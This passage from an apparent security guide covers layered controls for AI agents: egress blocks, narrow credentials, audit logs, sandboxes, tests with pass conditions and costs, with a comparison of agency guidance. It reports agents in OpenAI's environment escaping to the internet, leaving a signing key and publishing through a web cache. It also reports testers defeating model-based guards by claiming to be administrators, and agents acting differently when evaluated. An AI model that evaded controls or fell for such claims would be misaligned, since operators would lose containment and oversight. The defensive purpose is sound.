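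Revocation works only if services check permissions at every request. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical customer support agent that relies on permissions it received at start-up. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still use those old approvals to change customer accounts. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, wrote this guidance with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

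Audit records reveal an attack only if the agent's credentials don't let the agent change those records. In another of the agencies' examples, a maintenance agent can write to most files on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The company also needs intact records to work out which snapshot predates the compromise.

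The egress block and the gateway also depend on keeping credentials away from the agent. NVIDIA's testers extracted secrets through the chat when the network was closed to them. An agent that holds the mail password and can connect directly to the mail service can bypass the gateway's limits on email.

### Why layers must fail independently

Suppose two filters each miss 1 attack in 100. If their failures are unrelated, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both (1/100 × 1/100).

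Now suppose half of each filter's failures have a common cause, such as a faulty list that both filters use. This cause makes both filters fail together once in 200 attempts. They also fail together for separate reasons about once in 40,000 attempts, which hardly changes the total. The pair therefore misses about 1 attack in 200, 50 times as many as it would if the failures were unrelated.

If each filter fails with probability p and a share c of its failures has a common cause, then:

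P(both fail) ≈ cp + ((1 − c)p)²

The table uses p = 1/100 and adds a third filter with the same common cause:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two filters both fail | Three filters all fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When half the failures have a common cause, adding a third filter to the original two barely improves reliability. Reducing that share to 10% makes the two filters more than four times as reliable.

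The real figures could be worse, because the calculation treats attacks as random, whereas a capable attacker will look for the common cause. OpenAI advises companies to assume that AI models may attack the control systems, and to add controls against that.

### Where common causes come from

If the same Kubernetes role can edit the network policies, the gateway's rules and the snapshots, anyone who obtains it can disable all three. The triage company prevents the deletion of customer records with two controls: the database account can only read, and the gateway has no tool that deletes. The second control adds little protection if one administrator account can change both. The company should give them separate administrators and keep its backups and cloud firewall in accounts that the cluster's administrators can't change.

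A single proxy may filter outbound traffic, add credentials and write the log. This is convenient, but a flaw in the proxy could let an agent reach new destinations with real credentials and leave no record. An independent firewall should limit where the proxy can connect, and the receiving services should keep their own logs. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

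OpenAI's shared package service gave agents a route to the internet, a message board and a place to leave the signing key. Its failure therefore undermined the network block, the separation between runs and the later clean-up.

NVIDIA found that companies most often try to protect agents with instructions to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a second model that reviews inputs or outputs. Both defences depend on a language model's judgement, and the testers reliably defeated them, often just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. ASD's ACSC recommends approval by several agents for moderate-risk actions, and by a person as well for high-risk ones. But agents that run the same model and read the same text may all make the same mistake, so their approvals shouldn't count as independent.

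### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

After the July intrusion, OpenAI redesigned its research environment on the assumption that attackers may compromise any single workload, service or machine.

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. It applies the same requirement to software that could be compromised while processing a model's output, such as a program that scores the model's answers.

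Two separate sets of network controls restrict this code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that escapes its virtual machine might be able to remove the first set, but the second would still apply. Other controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that the code can still contact, and it monitors approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

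A single fault in this design could still affect several workloads or controls at once. Some high-risk workloads can use a service that supplies cached internet content. If many workloads share that service, a flaw in it could affect all of them. Agents published material through OpenAI's web cache in May. The two network layers are also independent only if no single account can change both.

OpenAI was still introducing these measures in August. It said it had tested the environment with simulated attacks but gave no results. The design is a useful model, but there is little public evidence of how well it works.

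The triage company can build a smaller version. Kata provides the virtual machine, a Kubernetes network policy limits each pod, and a cloud firewall limits the part of the network that contains the agents' machines.

### Five tests and their pass conditions

A control that works today may fail after an update. OpenAI warns that security gaps often result from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. The triage company could therefore run the following tests every month and after any major change. The time limits are invented, and each company should set its own based on how much harm its agent could do in that time.

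| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden connection | From inside the bug-reproduction pod, tries to reach a server that the company runs on the internet for this test | The connection fails, the server receives nothing and an alert arrives within 5 minutes |
| Decoy secret | Tries the decoy password from inside the pod | The login fails, and an alert identifying the pod and the run arrives within 5 minutes |
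| Out-of-scope call | Asks the gateway for a file from a second repository, then asks the code host directly with the agent's approved token | The gateway and the code host each refuse, and both record the refusal |
| Deleted log | Tries to delete an audit record with the agent's account, then deletes the newest record from a copy of the log as an administrator | The storage refuses the first attempt, and a comparison with the hash saved elsewhere reveals the second |
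| Timed restore | Restores the agent and the customer database from backups in a closed test environment | The agent handles a test bug report within 60 minutes, revoked credentials still fail and the gateway blocks repeated notices |

In the deleted-log test, the company has to save the latest hash elsewhere before the tester removes the record. An employee who doesn't normally restore systems should do the timed restore, since the usual expert may be away during a real incident.

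The tester should also check each layer separately, because if both are on during every test, one can be broken for months without anyone noticing. In a test copy of the cluster, the tester removes the pod's network policy and confirms that the cloud firewall still blocks the forbidden connection. The tester then restores the policy, opens the firewall and tries the connection again.

Passing hundreds of tests can't establish a very low failure rate. A filter that misses 1 attack in 100 still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A small company will learn more by testing each layer and looking for causes of failure that the layers share.

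Fixed tests also check only the routes that testers thought of. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to search continuously for weaknesses. The triage company could let an agent look for a way out of a test environment that contains invented customer data and no working credentials. The July intrusion began in a hacking test, so this environment needs at least as much isolation as the real one. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, and that current evaluation methods only partly reflect real conditions.

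### What the controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the models being monitored, meaning the computing power they use as they run. The share varies substantially between workloads, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company didn't say how much of its total computing power it monitors. If a company monitored half of its inference at this rate, its total inference compute would rise by 10%.

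The triage company can't use this figure as its own budget, because OpenAI's system inspects the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model generally can't do. The company could instead have a second model read the agent's audit records. The cost would depend on that model's price and how much it reads.

Better controls can also delay work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores, on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many workloads for its Astra model still had to move to the new environment.

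The triage company would face similar problems on a smaller scale. Strict sandbox limits make tasks more expensive, as Davidovich and colleagues found, and strict rules on tool calls can stop legitimate work. Employees also have to maintain allowlists, review alerts and run the tests. ASD's ACSC notes that agents' long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs in which useful signals are hard to find.

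The company can measure these costs by running the agent on the same old bug reports with and without each control. If all the controls together cost more than the agent saves, an ordinary program or a simpler process may be better. The agencies recommend considering such alternatives before choosing an agent.

### What current guidance puts first

None of the guidance compared here is binding on private companies. CISA and its partners recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The triage agent might not qualify, because it handles customer data and runs strangers' code.

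The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote that guidance and published its own interim advice on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises companies not to rely only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. The NCSC also says companies should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model. It was still preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

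NVIDIA bases its list on attacks by its own testers, mostly against agents that employees use through chat. It puts access to the agent first, then the sandbox, egress and secrets, in what it describes as a rough order of importance.

| Guidance | What comes first | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, May 2026 | Low-risk tasks and minimal privileges | Separate agents from other systems, with human approval for outbound connections where errors are costly | A separate identity for each agent and credentials that expire when the job ends |
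| UK NCSC, August 2026 | Deciding how much autonomy the agent needs | Deny by default where possible, especially for higher-risk agents | A separate identity for each agent and short-lived credentials where possible |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | Restricting who can use the agent | Deny by default at every boundary | Short-lived tokens, with lasting secrets out of the agent's reach |

NIST has not yet published an equivalent list for agents, but it plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to different kinds of AI. On 20 October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single agents and groups of agents only as proposed use cases. In its request for information in the Federal Register (2026), NIST named least privilege as an existing defence and recognised that even an uncompromised model can be a security risk. *Summary Analysis of Responses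 to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security practices still apply but need adapting for agents.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a top ten for agentic applications. ASD's ACSC recommends that companies use OWASP's work to identify what could go wrong. The agencies also warn that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks specific to agents.

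### Starting with egress or with credentials

A company that has neither control must choose which to introduce first. An egress block can be quick to install, since one short policy covers every pod in a namespace. It limits where the agent can send any secret, even a forgotten one, so the company doesn't first have to find every secret the agent might discover. Limiting where data can go matters because nobody can recall it after it leaves. Egress controls also slowed NVIDIA's testers. A practitioner quoted by Information Security Buzz calls identity and permissions the obvious starting point but argues that network access deserves equal attention, because an agent that gets stuck may download new tools.

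It makes sense to start with credentials because much of the harm can happen inside services the agent is allowed to use. CISA and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one of its minor tools can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. An egress block wouldn't stop this, because the agent needs those systems. Narrow credentials would reduce what the attacker could change, and short-lived ones would also limit how long a leaked copy could be used.

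If the triage company only blocked egress, its agent could still read 200 repositories and email their contents to an outsider. If it only narrowed the agent's credentials, the agent could read just one repository, but its code could still send that repository anywhere and try to attack other pods. A company whose agent runs strangers' code and needs few outside services has good reason to start by blocking egress. If the agent can change or delete production data, the company should narrow the agent's credentials first.
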